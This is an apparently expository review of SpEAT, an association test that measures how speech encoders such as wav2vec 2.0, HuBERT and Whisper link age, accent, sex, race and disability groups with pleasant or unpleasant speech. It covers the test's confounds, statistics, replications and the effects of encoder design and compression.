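*Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Affective and Semantic Valence Among Women* describes how Itkes and colleagues distinguish affective valence, the pleasantness of a feeling, from semantic valence, the knowledge that something is good or bad. Someone who feels happy when looking at a family photo experiences affective valence, while someone who recognizes it as a happy photo, perhaps without feeling anything, relies on semantic valence.

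Tests of text models measure semantic valence. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026), for instance, defines valence as a word's semantic association with pleasantness or unpleasantness. A test of videos can measure something similar, because videos depict pleasant and unpleasant things. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora and Reveals Challenges* (2026) checks its scores for ten categories of images against people's valence ratings of pictures.

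SpEAT's valence sets are closer to affective valence, although an actor portrays the emotion and a listener hears it, and neither has to feel it. The IATs behind the human benchmarks use pleasant and unpleasant words. An encoder and human participants could therefore associate the same speakers with pleasantness for different reasons. *We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence* urges researchers to define valence explicitly so that readers can tell which studies are comparable.

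*Behind a Voice There is a Speaker*, a review of research on vocal emotion, reports some evidence that listeners tend to trust voices with a positive tone more, and that this link may extend to vocal expressions without emotion. If so, people whose ordinary voices resemble happy speech would get some of the trust that happy speech gets.

But a voice that sounds happier is not always liked more. In *Human Vocal Attractiveness as Signaled by Body Size Projection*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2013) synthesized a male voice and varied its pitch and its formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth. In one experiment, 16 women rated how attractive each version sounded. In another, 16 women rated the versions from angry to happy. Lower pitch and more closely spaced formants made the voice sound both more attractive and angrier. Attractiveness is only one form of liking, but a test that used happy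 speech to represent pleasantness would treat the less attractive male voices as more pleasant.

A SpEAT score is therefore fairly direct evidence of how a system might estimate a speaker's emotion, but much weaker evidence of how positively a model or its training data represents a group.

### The pleasant and unpleasant recordings

Slaughter and colleagues took their pleasant and unpleasant recordings from the *Morgan Emotional Speech Set*, which Morgan published in 2019. It contains 1,800 recordings of six white American actors, three women and three men aged 19 to 21, reading neutral sentences in a happy, calm, sad or angry voice. Ten listeners aged 19 to 28 rated how pleasant the recordings sounded. From each actor, Slaughter and colleagues selected the ten recordings with the highest average rating and the ten with the lowest, which gave them 60 pleasant and 60 unpleasant recordings.

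Some algebra shows why it helps to use the same actors in both sets. Let u(w) be the vector of a target recording w, rescaled to length 1, and let m(A) and m(B) be the averages of the rescaled vectors in the pleasant and unpleasant sets. The formula for s then becomes

s(w, A, B) = u(w) · (m(A) − m(B))

where the dot means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. The 120 valence recordings therefore affect the score only through m(A) − m(B), the direction from the average unpleasant recording to the average pleasant one. Anything that an actor's voice adds to all of that actor's recordings contributes to both averages and roughly cancels out. The youth of the actors, for example, should not by itself pull young target voices towards the pleasant set.

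The formula also shows that an unwanted influence matters only if it differs between the two target groups and the encoder represents that difference at least partly along the direction from unpleasant to pleasant.

The way these six people change their voices to sound happy or angry does not cancel out. If older people or speakers of African American English express happiness differently, the direction may fit them less well. Slaughter and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the six actors and on the ten listeners, whose race Morgan did not report. *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (2024) uses the same collection for its valence sets, so any peculiarity of the six voices could affect its scores too.

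The selection rule also ranks recordings by pleasantness alone, so the unpleasant set could be mostly sad, mostly angry or a mixture. The direction from unpleasant to pleasant would run partly from subdued to lively speech if the unpleasant recordings were mostly sad, and might run the other way if they were mostly angry. Morgan's listeners also rated activation, meaning how aroused or energetic the speaker sounded, and Morgan provides these ratings on request. A researcher could use them to choose pleasant and unpleasant recordings with equal activation. Requiring the same sentences in both sets would remove another possible difference.

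Slaughter and colleagues knew of no other public collection of standard American speech with valence ratings. *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (Livingstone and Russo, 2018) presents a broader collection, with 24 professional actors and 247 raters. The raters judged validity, intensity and genuineness instead of valence, so a test would have to rely on the emotion labels. RAVDESS would still be suitable for checking whether an encoder places one collection's happy and angry speech on the correct sides of another's.

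For additional tests with British speech, Slaughter and colleagues used the EU-Emotion Stimulus Set. Each valence set held 54 recordings, three from each actor, which implies 18 actors. The actors varied in age, and at least 20 listeners rated each recording. The ratings were not significantly related to the actor's sex or age. This is a stronger design than one with six students' voices and ten raters, but the British accents make it less suitable for American target groups.

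### The recordings that stand for groups

The human benchmarks came from tests that used pictures or very short recordings. Slaughter and colleagues chose longer recordings for most groups because a single word may not fully convey an accent. They also followed the IAT guideline that participants should be able to tell the groups apart easily, so their "young" speakers are 18 or 19 years old and their "old" speakers are 57 to 93.

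Four of the six tests use the Speech Accent Archive, in which more than 2,800 people read the same English paragraph. The disability test uses TORGO, a database of recordings of people with and without dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles. The race test combines two collections of interviews, the Buckeye Corpus for white speakers and the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) for African American speakers.

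| Test | Source | What the speakers say | Recordings per group | What the groups have in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abled and disabled | TORGO | Read phrases | 60 | Sex, text |
| European American and African American | Buckeye and CORAAL | Spontaneous interview answers | 60 | Sex, approximate age, interviewer's sex |
| Female and male | Speech Accent Archive | Read paragraph | 60 | Age, text |
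| Human and synthetic | Speech Accent Archive and Microsoft voices | Read or synthesized paragraph | 57 | Sex, text |
| US and Korean accent | Speech Accent Archive | Read paragraph | 59 | Sex, age, text |
| Young and old | Speech Accent Archive | Read paragraph | 58 | Sex, text |

Matching prevents some mistakes. For example, if the old group contained more men than the young group, an association with sex could look like one with age. Every recording in the Speech Accent Archive comes from a different person, so no single voice can dominate a group. The synthetic group is less varied, with 19 voices at three speeds each.

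The race test required more work because people in interviews say different things. Slaughter and colleagues isolated the interviewees' speech, removed other noises and excluded speakers under 18. They then sorted the remaining speakers by sex and age (under 30 or over 40) and took 15 recordings from each of the four combinations. The clips in the two groups did not differ significantly in average length (p = 0.90).

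They also checked whether one group talked about nicer things. Five programs that rate the sentiment of text scored the transcripts on 16 measures. Only one measure differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.02), and it favoured the group that the speech encoders tend not to favour. With 16 comparisons at a threshold of 0.05, about one such result is likely by chance. The check makes a large difference in content improbable, but it could miss a small one. With 60 transcripts per group, each comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

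Two of the groups are narrower than their labels. One is disabled people, represented by speakers with dysarthria, a speech disorder that can result from cerebral palsy, brain injury, Parkinson's disease or other causes. Many disabled people speak no differently from anyone else, and the human benchmark for this test comes from pictures of disabled people who may or may not have had a speech disorder. Slaughter and colleagues chose dysarthria because it is easy to hear and recordings are available, and they cite earlier work in which listeners found dysarthric speech noticeably unpleasant. Their result therefore applies to one kind of speech and is little evidence about associations with deafness, blindness or wheelchair use.

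Similarly, CORAAL contains recordings of speakers of African American Language, a dialect that not every African American speaks. The human race test used faces, so it did not involve dialect. The matching also does not account for the speakers' home region, so regional accents might contribute to the difference.

### Tone that matching cannot remove

The transcript check covers what people said in the interviews but not how they said it. One group may have been more relaxed, or had a friendlier interviewer. If its members sounded happier, an encoder that placed their recordings nearer to happy speech would be representing them accurately. Listeners' ratings of the target recordings could settle this, but the published checks do not include them. Such ratings are feasible to collect. In *Talker differences in perceived emotion* (Young, Morgan and Ferguson, 2025), 26 listeners rated the emotions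 they heard in neutral sentences from 41 speakers.

Reading the same paragraph does not guarantee the same tone either. People often switch to "clear speech", a slower and more careful style, when they think a listener may struggle to understand them. *Perceived Anger in Clear and Conversational Speech* reports that listeners described clear speech as angry more often than conversational speech, though the size of the effect varied by speaker. A Korean speaker who reads an English paragraph with great care could therefore sound slightly angrier than an American who reads it casually. The accent test would count that difference as an association with the accent, even though it came from the reading situation.

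The differences between women's and men's voices overlap with emotion partly because of anatomy. Men have longer vocal folds, which lower the pitch of the voice, and longer vocal tracts, which bring the formants closer together. *Good vibrations* (Kamiloğlu, Fischer and Sauter, 2020) reviewed 108 studies of positive emotion in the voice, 26 of which compared it with neutral speech. Happy speech was generally louder than neutral speech, and its pitch was higher and more variable. Between five and 14 studies supported each of these patterns, and no more than two contradicted any of them. Fewer studies found that the first two formants were also higher. Women's neutral speech thus differs from men's in some of the same ways that happy speech differs from neutral speech.

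The difference in pitch between male and female voices can also be much larger than the change in pitch that makes a voice sound happier. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, raising the pitch by two semitones was enough to make synthetic voices of either sex sound happier, and the female voice was 12 semitones above the male one. An encoder that represented only pitch might therefore place women nearer to happy speech.

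Whether pitch counts as a confound depends on the claim. It is a rival explanation if the claim is that the encoder has absorbed a social attitude from its training data. If the claim is only that the encoder represents women's voices as similar to positive emotion, pitch may simply be how it does so. Human results are similarly ambiguous. *The adaptive value associated with expressing and perceiving angry-male and happy-female faces* reports that people see androgynous faces as more female when the faces are happy and more male when they are angry.

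A weakness of the pitch explanation is that Kamiloğlu and colleagues compared happy speech with neutral speech, while SpEAT compares pleasant with unpleasant speech. Angry speech is often loud and high-pitched too, and calm recordings in the pleasant set would lower its average pitch. The two valence sets may therefore differ less in pitch than happy and neutral speech do. Measuring the pitch of the 120 recordings would show how much they differ, and scoring plain acoustic measurements instead of embeddings would test the explanation more fully.

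### Differences between microphones and rooms

In the race test, every white speaker comes from one corpus and every African American speaker from another. Slaughter and colleagues describe both corpora as recorded on high-quality equipment, but good recordings can still differ in microphone, room and volume. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, lists such differences among the sources of bias specific to speech, since the recording channel can act as a proxy for a demographic group.

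Audio models do retain this kind of information. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, studied CLAP, a model that represents sounds and written descriptions in one shared space. They added simulated room echo to clean recordings of 110 English speakers and fitted a linear formula to predict the amount of echo from the embeddings. For speakers not used to fit it, the formula explained 92% of the variation in echo. A second formula predicted loudness equally well. The results were similar in eight other audio models, except that some designs retain no loudness information because they ignore overall volume.

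Such differences matter for a SpEAT score if they lie along the direction from unpleasant to pleasant. Echo may do little harm if the actors recorded all their emotions in the same room, because both valence sets would then have similar echo. Loudness is more worrying because it also changes with emotion. If the pleasant recordings were louder than the unpleasant ones, a corpus recorded at a higher volume could be closer to the pleasant set. Setting all clips to the same volume would remove this problem.

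The danger is better documented for the disability test. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases to validate automatic dysarthric speech*, estimated the ratio of speech to background noise in TORGO. It averaged 2.1 decibels for speakers without dysarthria and −4.0 for speakers with it, so the noise was about four times as strong, relative to the speech, for the dysarthric group. They then trained seven kinds of classifier to identify dysarthric speakers, once from the speech and once from only the parts of the recordings without speech, where dysarthria can't be heard. Five of the seven did considerably better without the speech, and one of them went from 71% to 100%.

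*Enhancing Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Severity Classification with DSSCNet and Cross-Corpus Adaptation* (2025) mentions that TORGO contains recordings from both a head-mounted and a directional microphone, so the groups in a SpEAT could also differ in how many clips come from each.

The noise evidently reaches the model, although one result from Schu and colleagues seems to suggest otherwise. A classifier that used wav2vec 2.0 without further training of the encoder, and averaged its vectors over time as SpEAT does, reached only 58% accuracy on the parts without speech. They suggest that such encoders are less sensitive to noise because of their training data. But the same classifier reached only 56% on the speech itself, so it may have been too weak to find either signal. When they also trained part of the encoder, on a second database, UA-Speech, accuracy on the parts without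 speech was about 98%.

Slaughter and colleagues repeated the disability test with UA-Speech, which has an even larger noise difference between the groups. They used a noise-reduced version, which should help, but the noise reduction could leave traces of its own. A simple control would be to run SpEAT on the pauses alone. Any clear difference between the groups there would have to come from the recordings rather than the speakers' voices.

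### Other ways to represent pleasantness

A speech test could use spoken words to return to semantic valence, which the text tests relied on. Someone would read "love", "murder" and the rest of the text tests' word lists in the same flat tone, and the target groups would stay the same. This only works if the encoder represents what words mean as well as how they sound. The Spanish search experiment with XLSR-53 showed that an encoder can match a spoken word to the same word in a sentence, but sound alone is enough for that. Spoken names of flowers and insects would make a good first check, as written ones did for text models.

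Researchers can also keep the attribute words in writing and use a model that handles both audio and text. In *CLAP*, Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues (2022) trained an audio encoder and a text encoder together on about 128,000 pairs of sounds and captions. Training moves each sound's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. Researchers can then use cosine similarity to compare a recording directly with a written word, without changing the formula for d.

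Such a model would allow both kinds of test on the same voices. A researcher could score the target recordings against happy and angry speech, and then against written words such as "love" and "murder". If women's voices were nearer to happy speech but no nearer to pleasant words, the first score would reflect tone of voice more than regard for women. A brief literature search found no association test of social groups that uses spoken pleasant words or a joint audio-text space.

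The original CLAP would be a poor choice for this experiment. Elizalde and colleagues tested whether it could match voices to sentences such as "this person is feeling [emotion]". It was right 17.8% of the time with six emotions and 16.0% with eight, where guessing would give 16.7% and 12.5%. They attribute this to the training captions, which mostly describe sound events and scenes and rarely concern speech. After additional training on labelled emotions, accuracy rose to 68% and 64%, which suggests that the original model had trouble connecting voices with words. If a model cannot connect a cheerful voice with the word "happy", a researcher would learn nothing from finding no association between a group and "love".

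A later version of CLAP, which Martel and colleagues used, was trained on data that included speech and might do better, but it would need to pass the emotion check first. Its embeddings still retain echo and loudness. Martel and colleagues found that written descriptions of echo correspond to the echo in recordings, so a written attribute could reflect the room as well as the speaker. The wording would also matter, as it did in the image model CLIP. In the original CLAP, accuracy on everyday sounds ranged from 79% to 83% depending on the phrase around the label.

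## What the tests found in sixteen speech encoders

Slaughter and colleagues ran six group comparisons on 16 encoders. Of the 96 scores, 79 were positive, meaning the encoder placed the group people favour closer to pleasant speech. Nearly every encoder showed this pattern in five of the comparisons, but most did not in the sixth, which compared human and synthetic voices.

The encoders were three versions of wav2vec 2.0, three of HuBERT, three of WavLM and seven of Whisper. Slaughter and colleagues tested several sizes from each family because developers do not always use the largest and it was unclear whether related encoders would share the same associations. All the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT versions were trained on audiobooks that volunteers recorded for the LibriVox project. Two of the WavLM versions were also trained on podcasts, YouTube videos and recordings of European Parliament events.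 Four of the Whisper versions were trained on 97 languages and three on English only.

### Results by group

| Comparison | Human D | Encoders with a positive d, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Young over old | 0.49 | 15 |
| Abled over disabled | 0.45 | 14 |
| European American over African American | 0.37 | 14 |
| Human over synthetic voices | 0.33 | 6 |
| US over Korean accent | 0.32 | 15 |
| Female over male | 0.31 | 14 |

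The last column adds up to 78, but the reported total is 79. The total is probably right, because the paper also gives it as 82%, and 78 out of 96 would round to 81%. If so, one of the six counts is too low by one, which does not materially affect the results. The published abstract of Slaughter and colleagues gives only "14 or more" for the five consistent comparisons, so it can't be used to check the exact counts.

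An encoder's bias counts as human-like if its score has the same sign as the human score. A score of 0.02 counts as much as a score of 1.2, and the sizes of D and d are not comparable. The criterion is still a real test because swapping the two groups would flip the sign, so an encoder cannot agree with people by giving high scores to everything.

Agreement in 14 or 15 of the 16 encoders would be rare if each encoder's sign were an independent coin toss. At least 14 would match the human direction about 0.2% of the time, and at least 15 about 0.03%. Six or fewer matches, the result for synthetic voices, would occur 23% of the time.

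But the tosses are far from independent. Every encoder processed the same target recordings and the same 120 recordings by Morgan's six actors, and many were trained on the same audiobooks. If the old speakers' recordings happened to share some property with the unpleasant ones, such as a slower pace, all 16 encoders could respond to it. In the extreme case, where the encoders always agree, the experiment amounts to six coin tosses with five heads. A fair coin gives at least five heads in six tosses 11% of the time.

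An analysis of variance by Slaughter and colleagues suggests that encoders from the same family tend to have similar scores on a given comparison, although the evidence is thin (p = 0.048). The Whisper scores on the race test, for example, are close together. No family scores higher than the others across all comparisons. The seven Whisper results are therefore weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, and a developer can't assume that a result for Whisper also holds for WavLM.

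This dependence matters a good deal for the broader claim that speech encoders favour young speakers or American accents, but little for describing how a particular encoder represents these recordings.

### Significance and standard errors

Of the 79 positive scores, 63 are significant at 0.01 in the permutation test, and 46 are still significant at the corrected threshold of about 0.0001. The 16 that are not significant at 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

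These counts also roughly indicate how large the scores are. With about 60 recordings per group, a score must reach about 0.7 to pass the corrected threshold, so nearly half of the 96 scores are at least medium by Cohen's labels. Because the test is one-sided, the counts don't indicate the size of the negative scores, most of which come from comparing human and synthetic voices.

Slaughter and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate how much d depends on the particular recordings. They drew recordings at random from each target group, putting each one back before the next draw, and then recalculated d. They repeated this 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the resulting scores is the standard error. Where the recordings came in matched pairs, such as an abled and a disabled speaker saying the same phrase, they drew whole pairs.

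The average standard error was 0.75 with two recordings per group, 0.33 with 10 and 0.12 with 60. A score from two recordings per group is close to useless, because a margin of two standard errors on either side covers three quarters of the range from −2 to 2. With 60, the margin around a score of 0.5 runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.74, so the score is fairly certain to be positive but its size remains unclear. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of recordings, so halving it from 0.12 would take about 240 per group, while 12 per group would give an error of about 0.3. Slaughter and colleagues note that 12 is within the usual range for earlier association tests, so many published scores for text and images may be less precise than they appear.

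Even 0.12 understates the total uncertainty. The bootstrap keeps the encoder fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the score would change if the encoder were trained again on the same audio. Like the permutation test, it also treats recordings from the same speaker as independent, and it uses the same pleasant and unpleasant recordings every time.

There is some indirect evidence that replacing Morgan's recordings matters. In *Emo-bias*, Lin and colleagues scored their encoders for women against men with those recordings, then again with valence sets from other collections, including NNIME, which contains acted Mandarin speech. For the other collections, they published only the correlation between the scores and gender gaps in emotion recognizers built on the same encoders. With recognizers trained on English podcasts, the correlation was 0.44 for Morgan's recordings and −0.43 for NNIME.

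The gaps were identical in both calculations, so the scores themselves must have changed. Two lists of scores that correlate at 0.44 and −0.43 with the same third list can correlate with each other at no more than about 0.62. Changing the valence set therefore altered which encoders looked most biased. (NNIME also changes the language, and the correlations do not show whether any score changed sign.)

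### The same comparisons with other recordings

Slaughter and colleagues repeated four of the six comparisons with different target recordings. Three of the repetitions used the recordings from the human tests, so their results can be compared more directly with people's.

The disability result held with 55 words or short phrases per group from UA-Speech. But both databases have noisier recordings for the dysarthric speakers, so this repetition does not remove the main objection to the result.

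The researchers split the 128 recordings of Mitchell and colleagues, which consist of 16 phrases in eight voices, once to compare women with men and once to compare human with synthetic voices. Both average scores were similar to those in the main tests. The result for female voices is probably the closest match between people and encoders in the experiment, because both favoured the female voices in the same recordings. However, it rests on only four voices of each sex, and half of them are synthetic.

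With the original recordings from Pantos and Perkins, the average score across encoders favoured the Korean accent, whereas the human listeners had favoured the US accent.

Slaughter and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Each group had only eight recordings and a single speaker, who repeated a short phrase three times. The square-root rule would give a standard error of nearly 0.4 for eight recordings, so chance could reverse the score of a single encoder. Averaging over 16 encoders does not help much, since they all processed the same recordings. Anything unusual about one actor's voice would also count as part of his accent.

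These are good reasons to trust the larger test, with its 59 speakers per group, as the better measure of how encoders represent Korean accents. They help less with the comparison with people, because the human D also comes from two voices, and the participants did not react to those voices as the encoders did. For accents, then, the encoders agree with people only when encoders and people are tested on different speakers.

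### British speech

The tests on British speech did not reproduce the pattern. Slaughter and colleagues adapted an IAT by Romero-Rivas and colleagues (2021) in which two actresses, one with a prestigious British accent and one with a Spanish accent, read 16 neutral words and phrases. Each recording appeared twice, with and without background noise, so each group had 32 recordings but only one speaker. Ten of the 16 encoders favoured the British accent, about as many as expected by chance. In the human study, the separate values were 0.60 for the British accent and −0.46 for the foreign one.

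The British age test went the other way from the American one. Fourteen of the 16 encoders favoured the old speakers, whereas 15 of the 16 favoured the young in the American test. But the British groups had just 12 speakers each, and a small set of recordings can pull nearly all the encoders in one direction, so the 16 encoders do not amount to 16 independent tests.

The two age tests differ in too many ways to identify the cause. In the British test, the "old" group starts at 38 instead of 57, which makes the groups less distinct. Its valence sets came from the EU-Emotion Stimulus Set, whose actors portrayed 20 emotional states, while Morgan's actors portrayed four. Slaughter and colleagues suspect that the encoders also learned from much less British than American speech. They have no accent counts for the training data, but in Common Voice, a similar collection, about 47% of the English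 recordings labelled by accent are American and 16% are from England.

Scoring the American speakers against the British valence set, and the British speakers against Morgan's, would separate some of these causes. If young Americans were still more strongly associated with pleasantness when scored against the British set, the valence set would not be the cause. Slaughter and colleagues report no such test.

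### Later repetitions

Two 2024 papers by a team at National Taiwan University repeated parts of the experiment. They took their speakers from the Speech Accent Archive and their valence sets from Morgan, as the original tests did, so they show whether the results extend to other encoders but not to other recordings.

In *Emo-bias*, Lin and colleagues compared women with men on 15 encoders, most of which were not in the original experiment. All 15 scores were positive, and ten exceeded 0.8 with a plain average over layers. XLS-R, a multilingual successor to wav2vec 2.0, scored 1.06, so the association is not limited to encoders that learned only from English.

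*On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* tests for age, accent and sex bias in ten encoders: four sizes of wav2vec 2.0, three of HuBERT and three of MelHuBERT, a simplified HuBERT. All ten were trained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks, and all 30 scores were positive. The paper also applies SpEAT to traditional audio features, which involve no training. The table includes some results for the encoders and some for these features.

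| Representation | Young over old | US over Korean accent | Female over male |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.21 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| HuBERT Base | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| MelHuBERT Base | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Spectrogram (no training) | −0.32 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| MFCC, a compact summary of the spectrum (no training) | −0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

Only five of the 12 scores for the four traditional descriptions were positive. This partly answers the worry about shared recordings, because the recordings do not produce the human-like pattern with every representation. However, averaging a spectrogram over time blurs simple features such as the melody or rhythm of the voice, and the encoders could still be responding to those.

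The encoders also differ from people in how the comparisons rank by size, which the sign criterion cannot detect. Of these three comparisons, sex has the smallest human D but gives the largest score for eight of the ten encoders. Differences in how varied the recordings are may explain part of this. The result would also be expected if the encoders picked up an overlap in sound between women's voices and happy speech.

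The two wav2vec 2.0 encoders have the same basic design and training audio, yet on the sex test one scores 1.21 and the other 0.58. The difference is about five times the average standard error for 60 recordings, which suggests that how developers build and train an encoder can affect d more than which speakers a researcher samples.

A literature search found no repetition of the tests after 2024. Lin and colleagues' 2026 survey cites only the original paper and one of the two Taiwanese papers for SpEAT. *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (2026) examines speech encoders layer by layer, including Whisper's, but it compares groups on transcription and speaker identification errors, not on associations with valence.

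The evidence still comes from encoders designed in 2022 or earlier. For race, disability and synthetic voices, it comes from a single paper. All published target groups are people or synthetic voices speaking English.

### How the researchers explain the results

Slaughter and colleagues suggest that the associations come from co-occurrence in the training audio. If speakers with one style express positive emotion more often than others, an encoder might learn to represent that style as similar to positive emotion. They do not test this hypothesis. A test would require measuring how cheerful different groups sound in the training data, and almost nothing is known about who speaks there. For LibriVox, they cite an analysis by Weber (2021) of contributors whose names suggest a gender, which classed 45.3% as female and 54.7% as male. These figures do not describe how the readers sound.

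Co-occurrence is a more plausible explanation for some groups than for others. The audiobooks must contain plenty of women and men, so an encoder could learn a difference in their typical tone, if there is one. They probably contain few readers with a Korean accent and hardly any with dysarthria. An encoder would have little chance to learn how often such speakers sound happy, yet 14 or 15 of the 16 encoders match people's associations on these comparisons. A resemblance in sound seems more likely here, since slow, effortful speech might be more like the sad recordings than the happy ones.

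Scores for synthetic voices varied widely between encoders. Slaughter and colleagues suspect that the training data contained little or no synthetic speech. Without examples, each encoder would represent such voices in its own way. But rarity alone can't explain the variation, because dysarthric speech is probably also rare in the training data, and the encoders mostly agree on it.

Alternatively, people's preference for human voices may have little to do with tone. Participants in the IAT knew that some of the voices were machines and may have disliked them for that reason, while an encoder receives only the sound. The synthetic voices were also old, because Slaughter and colleagues wanted to match the human test from 2011. If those voices sounded flat, some encoders might have placed them near calm speech, which could belong to the pleasant set, and others near sad speech. Repeating the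 test with current synthetic voices, which can be made to sound cheerful or bored, would show how much of the result depends on tone.

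## Where the associations come from

An encoder could place a group's voices nearer to happy speech because the two sound alike, because they occurred together in the training audio, or because of how its developers designed and trained it. All three could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

If acoustic similarity causes the association, simple measurements of the sound should show it too. For example, women's voices and happy speech may both be high-pitched, so any representation that includes pitch should place them close together, whatever audio the encoder was trained on.

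Slaughter and colleagues hypothesize that the associations come from co-occurrence in the training audio. Encoders such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn to predict hidden stretches of a recording from the sound around them. If the women in the training audiobooks usually sounded cheerful, a cheerful sound would be a good guess for a hidden stretch of any woman's speech, and the encoder might come to represent even a neutral female voice as slightly cheerful. Training on audio in which the men sounded cheerful instead should then reverse the association score.

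If design matters, encoders with different designs should get different scores even when trained on the same audio. Design alone does not easily explain why so many different encoders show associations in the same direction, but it could determine how strongly they pick up an association from the sound or the data.

### Encoders against simple measurements

The most direct evidence comes from *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*, which compares ten encoders, all trained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks, with four standard descriptions of sound that involve no training. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) cuts a recording into short overlapping slices and measures how much of each frequency a slice contains. A spectrogram shows the strength of each frequency over time. A mel spectrogram groups the frequencies into bands that roughly follow human hearing, narrow at low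 frequencies and wide at high ones. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) summarize the shape of the mel spectrogram in a few numbers, which mainly reflect the resonances of the throat and mouth.

| Representation | Young over old | US over Korean accent | Female over male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten encoders, lowest d | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Ten encoders, average d | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Ten encoders, highest d | 0.52 | 0.69 | 1.33 |
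| MFCCs | −0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Mel spectrogram | −0.32 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Spectrogram | −0.32 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| STFT | 0.39 | −0.07 | −0.04 |

Of the 30 encoder scores, 27 are higher than all four simple measurements' scores on the same comparison. The gap is clearest for accent, where even the lowest encoder score is higher than any simple measurement's score. For sex, HuBERT Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base score more than twice as high as the MFCCs, the highest-scoring simple measurement.

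The paper concludes that encoders "amplify" social bias, and Lin and colleagues repeat this in their 2026 survey. The word fits the results for sex best, because MFCCs already give a positive score and most encoders give a larger one. For accent, the simple measurements show almost no bias to amplify. For age, the scores from both spectrograms favour the old speakers, so the encoders reverse the bias.

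Some encoder scores also contradict the claim. A small version of wav2vec 2.0 scores 0.07 for sex, well below the MFCCs, and two versions of MelHuBERT score 0.14 and 0.16 for age, below the STFT. Two more encoders score higher than the MFCCs for sex, but by less than 0.1, which is within the average standard error for 60 recordings.

The simple measurements are also an unreliable baseline. A spectrogram is the STFT with its values on a different scale, yet the spectrogram gives an age score of −0.32 and the STFT gives 0.39. Because rescaling can flip the sign, it is unclear which score reflects what is "in the sound".

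Another problem is that averaging over time blurs rhythm and melody. The averages might not distinguish Morgan's happy recordings from the sad and angry ones, and the paper does not report checking whether they do. If they don't, a score near zero would not show whether two kinds of voice sound alike. A better baseline would include average pitch, its variability, speaking rate and the length of pauses.

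Finally, an encoder can raise d without widening the gap between the groups if it reduces the variation among recordings, for instance by ignoring background noise.

### During training

The team also ran SpEAT on its encoders at intervals during the roughly 400,000 steps of training. At the start, when an encoder's internal values are random, d is not zero, and it is clearly higher for MelHuBERT than for the other two families.

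A network with random weights has learned nothing about social groups, but it applies the same transformation to every recording, so similar sounds tend to produce similar embeddings. Its bias scores can come only from the recordings and the network's design. MelHuBERT takes a mel spectrogram as input, while HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 take the raw sound wave, which may explain why the models' scores differ before training.

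The scores typically settle at positive values within 30,000 to 60,000 steps, roughly the first tenth of training, wherever they started. They tend to be higher late in training. Training therefore adds something to the random network's response to the sound.

That contribution is harder to identify. The encoders may have learned which speakers tend to sound cheerful, or they may have become better at representing pitch and voice quality, which would make an existing resemblance clearer. Every encoder trained on the same audiobooks, so the curves fit both explanations. The paper also reports no repeat runs from different random starting values, so some of the differences between encoders could be due to chance.

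### Shallow and deep encoders

To study the effect of design, the team trained two versions of each encoder, one with three wide layers and one with twelve narrow layers. Both versions have nearly the same number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network.

| Encoder | Age, 3 wide layers | Age, 12 narrow layers | Accent, 3 wide layers | Accent, 12 narrow layers | Sex, 3 wide layers | Sex, 12 narrow layers |
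|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| HuBERT | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| MelHuBERT | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 1.33 |

The shallow version scores lower in eight of the nine comparisons, though some of the differences are tiny. Parameter count matters less than depth. The Base encoders have twelve layers, like the narrow versions, and more than four times as many parameters, but they score higher in only five of nine comparisons.

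The two versions of wav2vec 2.0 were trained on the same audio with the same objective, but on the test for sex, one scores 0.07 and the other 0.85. Any co-occurrence in the audiobooks is therefore not enough to produce a high score in every network.

Three layers may be too few to represent emotional tone well, which would lower the shallow encoders' scores. The paper does not report how well these encoders perform on any task. SpEAT also adds up three layers for the shallow encoders and twelve for the deeper ones, which could affect the comparison.

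### Does compression make an encoder fairer?

Developers compress encoders so they need less computing power to run. The team tested four compression methods. Three are forms of pruning, which alternates between removing parts of a network and training the rest to compensate. Head pruning removes attention heads, the components that combine information from different moments of a recording. Row pruning narrows the layers that process each moment separately, and weight pruning removes individual connections. The fourth method, distillation, trains a new encoder with two to six layers to reproduce the original's output.

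The table shows the effects on wav2vec 2.0 Base. The last column gives the phoneme error rate, the percentage of speech sounds that a simple recognizer gets wrong when it uses the most heavily compressed encoder. The rate was 5.7% before compression.

| Method | d for age | d for accent | d for sex | Phoneme error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pruning | Lower | No clear change | No clear change | 18.8% |
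| Row pruning | Lower | Lower | Lower | 17.3% |
| Weight pruning | Mostly lower | No consistent change | No consistent change | 8.9% |
| Distillation | Mostly lower | Higher | Higher | 21.3% |

The paper recommends row pruning, the only method that lowers all three scores. But at its strongest setting, row pruning also triples phoneme errors, so the lower scores could mean the encoder has become less informative in general.

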